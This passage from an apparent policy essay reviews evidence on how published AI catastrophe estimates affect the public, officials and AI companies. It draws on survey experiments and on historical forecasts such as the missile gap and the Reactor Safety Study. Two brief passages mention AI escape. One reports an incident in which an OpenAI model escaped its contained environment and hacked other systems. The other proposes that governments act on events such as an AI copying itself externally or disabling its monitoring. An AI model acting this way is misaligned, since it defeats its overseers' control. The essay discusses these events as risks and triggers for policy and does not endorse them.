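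This is close to no effect. Those percentages mean roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down. If each person who moved were equally likely to move up or down, a gap at least that wide would occur about 6% of the time.

The way people entered their answers mattered more. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range. Before reading anything, people who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates, perhaps because the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made a low answer seem acceptable. People who used sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice.

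In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. After the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

One of the eleven texts was a control that argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was the third worst at raising p(doom), but people rated it the third most compelling. They may have simply agreed that AI will make music. Even so, these ratings are a poor guide to whether an argument changes anyone's mind about the danger. For example, one participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their p(doom) from 26% to 0%.

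Longer exposure seems to shift people's views more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers a Harvard event where Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes and then spent 48 minutes in discussion and answering questions. Among the 89 attendees who completed surveys before and after, the mean risk estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The table leaves out one person who had never heard of the topic.

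| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups started from similar estimates, so the newcomers were not just catching up with everyone else. Two people account for the fall among experts.

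Greg Kestin, the physicist who moderated, raised counterarguments throughout, but estimates still rose. Unlike in the first AI Impacts poll, Soares was there to answer these. However, Soares and Kestin wrote the paper themselves, the event had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. People who have just spent an hour with a speaker may also feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey.

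### Why an expert figure can lower the public's estimate

An appeal to expert opinion, a common argument among campaigners, did worst of the texts in the AI Impacts polls. The text said that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. Participants had just given their own estimates, which averaged 24% with a median of 11%, so the expert figure was lower than most of theirs. A commenter on the post suggested that participants had shifted toward the expert figure.

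Psychologists call this pull toward a given number "anchoring". Suppose a reader with an estimate p sees an expert figure a and moves a fraction w of the way toward it. The new estimate is p + w(a − p). If a is 5% and w is 0.2, a reader who started at 24% drops to 20.2%, while one who started at 1% rises to 1.8%. The average falls because the average starting estimate was above 5%.

Someone who guessed 24% without much thought and then learns that specialists say 5% has good reason to lower their estimate. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, found a similar shift in beliefs about jobs. Most people in their US and German surveys saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment. Scientific information about the likely effects reduced their concern, and the response depended on their prior beliefs.

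The commenter also suspected that people report a higher p(doom) than they believe, since the world would look very different if the typical person put the chance of extinction at one in nine. If so, the expert figure may have corrected some careless answers without changing anyone's beliefs.

All of these results come from very few people, so the expert argument could have come last by chance. If the main poll divided its participants evenly, only about 45 of them read that argument. In a group that size, the share moving up minus the share moving down has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, while the average difference for the whole poll was only 5 points.

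A better test would show some people the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers and others the 16.2% mean. If people gave the published figure a weight (w) of 0.2, those who initially estimated the risk at 24% would lower their estimate to 20.2% after seeing the median and to 22.4% after seeing the mean. A third group would read the same warning without a number. If that group's estimates rose while the other groups' fell, the number would be the cause of the fall.

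### Extinction stories and present harms

Critics of extinction warnings say that they distract from the damage AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and that this suits technology companies. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim about distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. A control group read nothing, and the other participants read five headlines with opening paragraphs about existential threats, present harms or AI's benefits.

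The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, ratings of how serious those harms would be dropped by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment showed no drop. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

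The experiments are good evidence against the idea that extinction stories make readers care less about bias or misinformation. They can't show whether the stories take up time and money that would otherwise go to those problems, because participants can rate every danger highly, while a legislature with a few weeks left in its session or a newspaper with one front page has to choose among them.

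More recently, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans between January and May 2026 for *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* In one part of the study, 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less faith in safety testing. The Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a real change than no change, were about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. Views therefore almost certainly shifted, though a Bayes factor doesn't measure how far. The result for fear of losing control of AI was inconclusive, perhaps partly because participants answered different questions on that topic before and after reading.

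The articles may have affected people more through their content than their style. When another 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI, describing the systems as if they could think and decide made little difference.

Losing faith in safety testing could lead someone to demand a law or to give up. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, an Oxford master's project by Johanna, provides some evidence about which is more likely. In its experiment with 1,200 Americans, most participants read a fearful, hopeful or mixed article about the risk of extinction, and the rest formed a control group. The fearful article covered only the dangers, while the hopeful one emphasized promising work to reduce them. The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, with 9% of its readers choosing the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group.

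All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator, by amounts that did not differ significantly. Average support was slightly higher among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they were more convinced that regulation would work. The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. The mixed article did not clearly outdo the others, though these results suggest that a message that is both frightening and practical might mobilize people best. Johanna also warns that the project tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and with only one article for each emotion, some other difference between the texts could explain the results.

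### From concern to policy support

The largest experiment on policy is about jobs. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read one of three statements by a fictitious politician or, in the control group, no statement. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI. The balanced one described the future as uncertain and promised some protection for workers and some promotion of AI. In the control group, 64% of people wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on AI and automation.

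| Statement | Change in demand for intervention (points) | Change in willingness to sign a petition (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |

Menon and Zhang, by contrast, found that predictions of job loss had no effect on policy preferences. They asked about particular policies, though, and on those the two experiments' results are closer. When Battiston and colleagues asked about groups of measures such as redistribution and education, every statement raised support slightly, including the optimistic one. A gloomy forecast can convince people that action is needed while leaving them undecided about which policies to support.

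The effects had also vanished when the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people again about two months later. In between, the United States had held a presidential election and Germany's government had collapsed. Reading a statement once is a weak test of what years of headlines might do, but the result suggests that a single published estimate will have little lasting influence on the public.

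Reassuring messages seem to reduce support for regulation, as the complacency account predicts. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found in an experiment with 2,142 Americans that positive messages about AI's environmental impact lowered support for regulating it. Neither this experiment nor the one with politicians' statements tested a low p(doom) as the reassuring message.

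Warnings may not be able to raise support much further in the United States. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording. That 19-point difference is much larger than the effect of any message in these experiments. The poll made people choose between two approaches, which tends to produce large majorities on questions they have barely considered.

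Focus groups in July and August 2026 were consistent with this. For *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the research firm Engagious had conservatives and liberals react to scripts about AI. Both groups backed six policies, including incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as grounds for that worry, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with the recent Hugging Face incident, named after the AI company, in which an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it and hacked others. Many participants were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

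This is the second sign, after the AI Impacts polls, that quoting authorities is a poor way to convince people of the danger. This evidence is only suggestive, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script and reports no numbers.

People's own reports of how much a message affected them deserve even more caution. In a pilot by Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic AI risk, after which 79% said they were more concerned and 80% more supportive of federal regulation. When AI Impacts instead asked people for a number before and after a message, two thirds gave the same number both times.

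### From support to action

Some advocates have concluded that they should stop talking to the public about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, based on a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The test included three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well. Existential risk came last overall but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

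The researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and say they aim to mobilize the public. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They didn't examine any of these explanations in the message test.

The method doesn't measure mobilization either. It only ranks messages against one another, so all of them might move many people to act, or none. The ranking also depends on how "compelling" people find a message, the rating on which the music text did so well. In the team's focus groups, people who cared a great deal about jobs rarely connected them with politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. Johanna's readers, by contrast, said they were somewhat more likely to look for information or start a conversation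 about AI risk after both the fearful and the hopeful article on extinction, though these were only intentions and the effects were small.

About 43% of participants in Battiston and colleagues' experiment said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% of the sample signed the real one when a link appeared at the end of the survey. Stated intentions may therefore be a poor guide to action. The researchers couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so the table shows effects on willingness to sign rather than on signing. The pessimistic statement raised demand for government action but did not make people more willing to sign. The balanced statement, which is probably the most like a careful forecast, made people less willing to sign than no statement did.

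Two experiments now under way won't fill the gap, because neither gives people a probability of catastrophe. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a trial with 1,500 people that shows a video about technology replacing or assisting workers, then measures one real choice, whether to opt in to improving their skills. *Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution*, a Japanese experiment due to run until March 2027, asks how many of every 100 workers have jobs that are highly exposed to AI.

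An experiment that compared published p(doom) figures and counted real signatures would have to be very large. If 3% of people signed after reading one figure and 4% after reading another, researchers would need about 5,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing just two figures would therefore take about 10,600 participants, nearly as many as Battiston and colleagues recruited in three countries.

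## How officials respond to stated odds, in experiments and past cases

Officials' reactions to published odds matter far more than the public's, because a regulator, a general or a president can stop a project or speed it up. Few experiments have tested officials, and the ones described here did not use odds of an AI catastrophe. Past cases fill some of the gap, because officials have acted on forecasts of Soviet missiles, reactor accidents, a flu epidemic and an asteroid impact, and the outcomes are now known.

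### Numbers, words and military decisions

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately estimated that a planned invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. In their written report, they told President John F. Kennedy only that it had "a fair chance". Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *Value of Precision* that the general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable. The invasion, at the Bay of Pigs, failed within days.

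Many officials still prefer words to numbers, because they fear that a number makes a guess look scientific and so encourages rash decisions. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested that fear with 407 national security officials at two US military colleges. Most were American officers around the rank of colonel, and a quarter were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies.

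Participants read fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Some saw the odds in words, such as "likely" and "very likely", and others saw percentages, such as 65% and 80%. All participants then rated their support for acting and for waiting for more information on seven-point scales. Officials at the second college judged only one version of the hostage rescue, with middling odds. The table shows how much support for acting changed when numbers replaced words.

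| Participants | Proposals | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials, first college | All three | −0.10 (p = 0.49) |
| The same officials | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.92 (p = 0.03) |
| 199 officials, second college | Hostage rescue, middling odds | −0.81 (p < 0.001) |
| 1,458 US adults online | All three | −0.45 (p < 0.001) |

Numbers did not make anyone more reckless overall. It is less certain whether they make officials more cautious. At the first college, only one of the nine versions of the proposals, the one in the second row, produced a significant result, and chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about a quarter of the time. But participants at the second college reacted to the same version in nearly the same way, so the effect is probably real for that scenario.

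The scenario may explain this caution. It gave a 65% chance that the hostages were in the building and an 80% chance that soldiers could bring them out alive if they were. The hostages would almost certainly die if the raid failed. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 52% chance of success, but people told only "likely" and "very likely" cannot do that calculation, and the phrases together sound much better than even odds. Friedman and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they leave open whether the caution came from thinking harder about the risks or from a dislike of basing decisions on numbers.

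Officials who saw numbers also favored delay more, with average support for it rising from 3.1 to 4.1 at the second college. In AI policy, the effect of such caution would depend on the proposal. An official asked to approve a more powerful AI system might overlook "some risk" but hesitate at "10%". If the proposal were an expensive pause in development, the same hesitation would delay the safeguard.

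Officials in the experiment also paid attention to how high the odds were, generally supporting proposals with good odds and opposing those with bad ones. But the stated odds covered a limited range, such as a 50% to 80% chance that the hostages were in the building, so the results are a poor guide to whether a minister would treat a 5% risk of catastrophe differently from a 20% one.

People seem to find it harder to give a probability as a number than to read one. In a second experiment, 208 officials and 1,561 online participants estimated the probability that various statements were true, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages had average squared errors 14% larger than those who chose from seven phrases. The gap shrank to between 6% and 8% when the researchers interpreted the phrases differently. It arose mainly because people using percentages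 gave more extreme answers, on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 for people using phrases. Among the more accurate half of participants, there was no significant difference.

If AI experts behave the same way, a few of the very high and very low p(doom) figures may result partly from asking for a percentage. The problem looks fixable, since two minutes of training significantly improved probability judgments in a study of 1,894 national security officials (Friedman 2025, *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*).

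### What gets a legislator's attention

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment on state legislators in the United States. In late 2021, the researchers worked with a think tank to email each of the roughly 7,300 legislators one of six messages, chosen at random. Some messages told a story, either about competition with China or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet, and a control message gave only basic facts about the think tank. The researchers counted how many legislators clicked on the material, or signed up for or attended a webinar.

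Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control message, and expert information did about equally well. This increase is relative, so if four in every 100 legislators had responded to the control message, about five would have responded to a story. Whether a message covered economic and geopolitical issues or social and ethical ones made no difference.

A click shows only that someone noticed a message, which is the first step toward action. A legislator who reads about China may want to speed AI up, while one who reads about the wrongful arrest may want to restrict it. Both themes drew equal interest, so the experiment can't show which response a warning would produce. None of the messages gave a probability of disaster, either.

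Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI laws were significantly more likely to engage with the emails. The emails went out a year before ChatGPT, when few states had passed such laws. A legislature that has already chosen its approach may pay less attention to a new estimate of AI risk.

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Across the surveys, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. Officials who feel inadequately informed have little basis for choosing between experts whose p(doom) figures conflict.

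Between the two surveys, support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The share who expected AI to have a negative overall effect by 2100 rose from 35% to 55%. ChatGPT and several well-publicized warnings from researchers came out in between, and the surveys can't separate their effects. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of most risks and benefits, but Democrats supported more of the proposed policies, which suggests that agreement about the danger may not produce agreement about laws.

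### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957, and weeks later used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies then had to forecast how many of these missiles the Soviets would deploy. The U.S. Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (February 1960) projected 35 on launchers by mid-1960 and between 140 and 200 a year later.

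The document was secret, but officials and journalists argued publicly about similar figures throughout the 1960 election campaign, in which Kennedy accused the government of letting the country fall behind. Historians now think the Soviet Union had about four operational ICBM launchers in 1961, so even the low end of the forecast for that year was about 35 times too high.

Evidence against the forecast arrived quickly. In April 1960 a small group of military and intelligence analysts told Allen Dulles, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), that they could find only one operational ICBM site in the Soviet Union. The agencies re-examined their evidence for the next estimate, the U.S. Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. But Kennedy did not receive an estimate that exposed the missile gap as a myth until September 1961. The CIA's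 *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* commemorates that event.

By then President Kennedy had already asked Congress, in March 1961, to pay for 29 Polaris missile submarines instead of the planned 19 and to double the capacity for producing Minuteman ICBMs. The build-up continued after the gap disappeared, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines.

The forecast was not the only cause of the build-up. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, a month before the request to Congress. Kennedy had also campaigned on a promise of stronger defenses, and the armed services wanted the weapons anyway. But there is good evidence that poor forecasts made the build-up larger, including a direct admission from the person who made the decisions, which is rare in cases of racing. McNamara said in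 a 1967 speech that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the gap compared likely Soviet missiles with the American missiles "as then programmed". The comparison therefore assumed that the United States would not change its plans. A forecast built this way tends to make itself wrong, because the side that seems to be losing will respond by changing its plans. A claim that China will overtake American AI by a certain date "on current trends" has the same structure.

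The forecast of a huge Soviet missile force eventually came true, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the missile gap helped set patterns that lasted throughout the nuclear arms race. The Soviet leadership had other reasons to build missiles, including its retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but the American build-up gave it another. This resembles Merton's example of two nations that arm themselves because each expects war.

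The missile forecasts also show that the margin format, however clear, cannot correct for the assumptions behind an estimate. Readers easily understood "140 to 200 missiles," but the true number was far outside that range. British analysts made more accurate ICBM estimates from much the same raw intelligence because they started from different assumptions.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted a forecast that would calm the public after its own research had caused it trouble. A 1957 report for the AEC described a reactor accident that could kill 3,400 people. Experts guessed that the chance was about one in a million per reactor each year. In 1965, an update found that the death toll could be much higher, and a contractor calculated that such accidents might happen as often as once in 500 years of reactor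 operation, or twice a year with 1,000 reactors. The AEC did not publish the update.

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in 1972 to calculate the odds properly. His team would trace the chains of failing valves, pumps and power supplies that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each failure, and combine the probabilities. Some AEC leaders had decided in advance how the result would help them. The general manager hoped it would "bury" the 1957 report, and James Ramey, an influential commissioner, added a section comparing nuclear power with everyday dangers such as cars and planes.

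The AEC relied on the Reactor Safety Study before it had the results. In September 1973, with most of the calculations still to do, Rasmussen told Congress that the study would probably be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. When another agency pressed the AEC to justify leaving the worst accidents out of its environmental reviews of new plants, the AEC wrote into the reviews that the study would deal with them. No published number caused this reliance on an unfinished study, which is one of the clearest signs of complacency in the case.

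The August 1974 draft of the Reactor Safety Study surprised even Norman Rasmussen, who directed it. It put the chance of a meltdown at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, about 59 times the old guess of one in a million. It also found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger than the large pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on. However, the study concluded that most meltdowns would do limited harm, and publicity for the final version emphasized this. The October 1975 press release said that a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance of fatal injury each year.

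By then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had replaced the AEC as regulator. After complaints from Congress, it appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in 1978. The group praised the method but could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. It found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty and that the executive summary described the study poorly. Lewis told the NRC that the summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1979).

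Ten weeks later, on March 28, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and the reactor core was badly damaged. Almost all the radioactive iodine stayed inside the plant.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that, by the study's own figures, such an accident "should have been expected" in the roughly 400 reactor-years that American plants had run. This conclusion is compatible with the odds of one in 17,000 and one in five billion because each number refers to a different event.

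| Event | Rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least one in 400 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| The "unlikely reactor accident" in the 1975 press release | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04% |
| A meltdown, according to the 1974 draft | 1 in 17,000 | 2.3% |
| An accident frequent enough to expect one in 400 reactor-years | 1 in 400 | 63% |

The one-in-five-billion figure concerned deaths among people living nearby, so the accident did not refute it. But a reader who took it as the chance of a serious accident would have been badly misled. Readers could easily make the same mistake with published AI odds, which also cover very different events.

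A December 1978 survey of Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff, which the agency released with its policy statement (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1979), found many mentions of the study but only a few cases where it had played a substantive part in licensing. Three cases needed a second look, including one that showed minor complacency, in which staff had cited the study to confirm that backup electrical supplies were safe enough and that work on the problem was moving at a reasonable pace. The survey's covering memo also raised the concern that staff might have used the results to "improperly allay concerns" elsewhere. The agency was reviewing its own work and could have missed some cases, but the survey doesn't suggest that the low odds determined many decisions.

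Neglecting the study's details probably did more damage. The President's Commission found that the NRC had not used the study systematically when reviewing designs, although the study had shown that small leaks like the one at Three Mile Island were much more likely than large ones. A plainer warning came in 1977, when a valve of the same kind stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators there also interfered with the emergency cooling. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC passed on clear instructions to other plants.

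The low odds did not reassure the public, whose support for nuclear power fell throughout the 1970s. The NRC's retraction did not halt policy either. At the time, President Jimmy Carter's administration was trying to speed up the approval of new plants, according to *Nuclear Reactors*, a MacNeil/Lehrer Report television program broadcast that same month.

Risk assessment recovered after the accident because it had identified the right weak points. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its support for the study's overall figure, it had told staff that they could still use the study's estimates to compare designs, as long as they took account of the criticisms. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history from the NRC, observes that risk assessment became more useful once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were the safest technology.

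### The swine flu program of 1976

In February 1976 a soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Several recruits there had caught a swine flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed more than half a million Americans. In March, David Sencer, director of the federal Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole population before winter. His memo called widespread swine flu a "strong possibility" but gave no probability.

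Even that uncertainty soon disappeared. David Mathews, the health secretary, relayed to the White House budget office a projection that the virus would kill a million Americans that year. On March 24 President Gerald Ford met a group of scientists, asked for a show of hands, heard no objections, and announced a program to vaccinate everyone in the country.

Vaccination began in October, but the expected epidemic never came. By mid-December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis. The government suspended the program. Later research suggested that the vaccine had caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 in all.

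The mobilization prompted by the warning does not appear to have prevented an epidemic. The virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix by the time vaccination started, and other countries escaped an epidemic without vaccinating their entire populations.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg wrote the official history, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), at the request of a later health secretary. They criticized the specialists for being too confident given thin evidence, and the officials for deciding more than they needed to in March 1976. Nobody had pressed the scientists to say how likely an epidemic was.

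Stating the odds might not have changed the decision to make a vaccine. If an epidemic would have killed a million people, a 2% chance of one meant 20,000 expected deaths, and a 20% chance meant 200,000. Either toll is so much worse than 400 cases of paralysis that it would have justified preparing.

Ford made a single decision to produce the vaccine and inject it. A stated probability might have led him to decide the two separately. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the committee that advised Sencer, wanted to know what evidence would justify going from a stockpile to mass vaccination. The officials never settled on an answer. Sencer's side had a serious argument that flu could spread across the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people. But the Southern Hemisphere's winter passed without an outbreak of swine flu, and the program had no rule for taking that into account.

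### An asteroid with thresholds

Asteroid agencies answered their version of Alexander's question years before they needed to, by agreeing internationally on criteria for each response. Astronomers issue a formal warning if an object more than 10 meters across has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. Space agencies begin planning possible deflection missions if an object more than 50 meters across has more than a 1% chance of hitting within 50 years. Preparations on the ground begin if an object more than 20 meters across has a 10% chance of hitting within 20 years.

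Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. It was probably between 40 and 90 meters across, large enough to devastate a city, and they thought it might hit Earth on December 22, 2032. The estimated chance of impact passed 1% in late January 2025, and the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its notice. Observatories, including the James Webb Space Telescope, made time to track the asteroid. The space agencies' planning group discussed it and decided it was too early to recommend a mission. On February 18, NASA's estimate reached 3.1%, the highest on record for an object of that size. Within a week it had fallen below 0.01%.

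The rise was a normal result of better measurements, though it looked alarming. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will pass somewhere along a strip 77 Earth-widths long that includes Earth, with every position equally likely. The chance of impact is then one in 77, or 1.3%. If new observations shorten the strip to 32 Earth-widths and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3.1%. Once the strip no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. Most asteroids that reach 3% will follow this path, because a 3% chance of impact means that about 97% of them will miss.

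The 3% estimate was above the threshold for warning people and collecting more data, but below the threshold for planning evacuations. Because these thresholds were already set, officials didn't have to decide under pressure how much risk was too much.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Number stated | Who stood to gain | Threshold agreed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | 140–200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961 | The US Air Force, Kennedy's campaign and Soviet leaders who boasted about their missiles | None |
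| Reactor Safety Study | From 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 5 billion a year, depending on the event | The AEC and the nuclear industry | An informal goal of 1 in a million for major accidents |
| Swine flu | A million deaths, with no probability | Ford, if the program succeeded in an election year, and health agencies seeking a larger role | None |
| Asteroid 2024 YR4 | Up to 3.1% | Hardly anyone, beyond publicity for asteroid research | 1% and 10%, with limits on size and date |

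Stating a number made mistakes easier to find, though it did not prevent them. Analysts could compare the missile forecast with photographs, and the Lewis group could examine the reactor calculations one by one. Sencer's "strong possibility" was compatible with almost any outcome, so critics and defenders of the flu program could argue about the phrase indefinitely.

Estimators' interests often influenced whether their estimates were too high or too low. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave the highest estimates of how many the Soviet Union would have. General Electric, which made reactors, put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency at less than one in 400 trillion, according to Wellock. Experts in three countries put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000, at least 40 billion times higher. An estimate from an interested party can still be right, but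 one that disappoints its sponsor deserves more trust. The AEC had not wanted the Reactor Safety Study's one-in-17,000 figure, which is the part of the study that changed how engineers thought about accidents.

This test is harder to apply to AI companies because they can gain from several kinds of forecast. A prediction that powerful AI will arrive soon helps attract investors, while a low p(doom) helps keep regulators away. Even a high p(doom) can help a company that presents itself as the most careful builder.

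Thresholds worked well in the asteroid case, but conditions were favorable. NASA and the European Space Agency separately calculated odds that peaked at 3.1% and 2.8%. The laws of motion are not in dispute, a few weeks of observation resolved the question of impact, and the forecast itself could not change the asteroid's path. A threshold can do little without these advantages. Reactor regulators set a goal of one in a million, but nobody could verify that a plant met it because that would have taken generations of operating experience.

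A rule requiring governments to act when p(doom) reached 10% would suffer from the regulators' problem even more, because each side could choose an expert whose number suited it. Alexander's question is easier to adapt. Governments could agree in advance on how to respond to observable events, such as an AI system copying itself to outside computers without permission or disabling its monitoring software. People who disagree about the odds of extinction can still agree on whether such an event has happened.

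## What AI companies did after estimates were published

AI companies have written safety policies, weakened them, and withheld a finished model. Any of these actions could be a response to published risk estimates. The best evidence of this would be a decision-maker citing an estimate at the time, preferably in private. Even then, a rival's progress, the prospect of revenue, or a bad test result may explain the decision just as well.

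### Fear of a rival

The clearest documentary evidence of racing predates OpenAI. On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", and OpenAI launched that December. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later made the email public.

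Altman wrote this privately, before the decision, and the reason he gave was a forecast about whether anyone could stop AI, not about the odds of catastrophe. A published warning probably mattered too. Three months earlier, Altman had written a blog post calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and had recommended *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on the danger by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone who believes that AI is that dangerous and also unstoppable has a reason to want it controlled by people they trust, which usually includes themselves.

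OpenAI's founders added a competitor to the AI race. They may have seen themselves as reducing the risk, since OpenAI began as a nonprofit that promised to share its research.

In a February 2023 post, Altman said that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, had spent years warning about superhuman AI. According to Altman, Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside the mainstream, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

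This is firsthand testimony, but Altman gave it more than seven years after the decision and may have been teasing an opponent. The mechanism is plausible even if "more than anyone" is an exaggeration. To warn that AI could kill everyone, Yudkowsky had to argue that enormously powerful AI was feasible, and an ambitious founder could accept that argument and ignore the advice not to build it. A timeline estimate may be even more likely to have this effect, because readers learn from it that powerful AI is coming without being advised not to build it.

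### Building what you warn about

Anthropic's founders, several of whom came from OpenAI, warn about the technology they build. In a letter to prospective shareholders, they say they founded the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic hopes to raise the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top" and argues that it works far better if the company is at the frontier.

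*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reproduces an exchange between Amodei and the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin listed signs that Anthropic was racing, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, an in-house chip team and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business. If so, they can be explained without a forecast, because a growing company that sells AI will buy more computers whatever its chief executive thinks about the risk of extinction.

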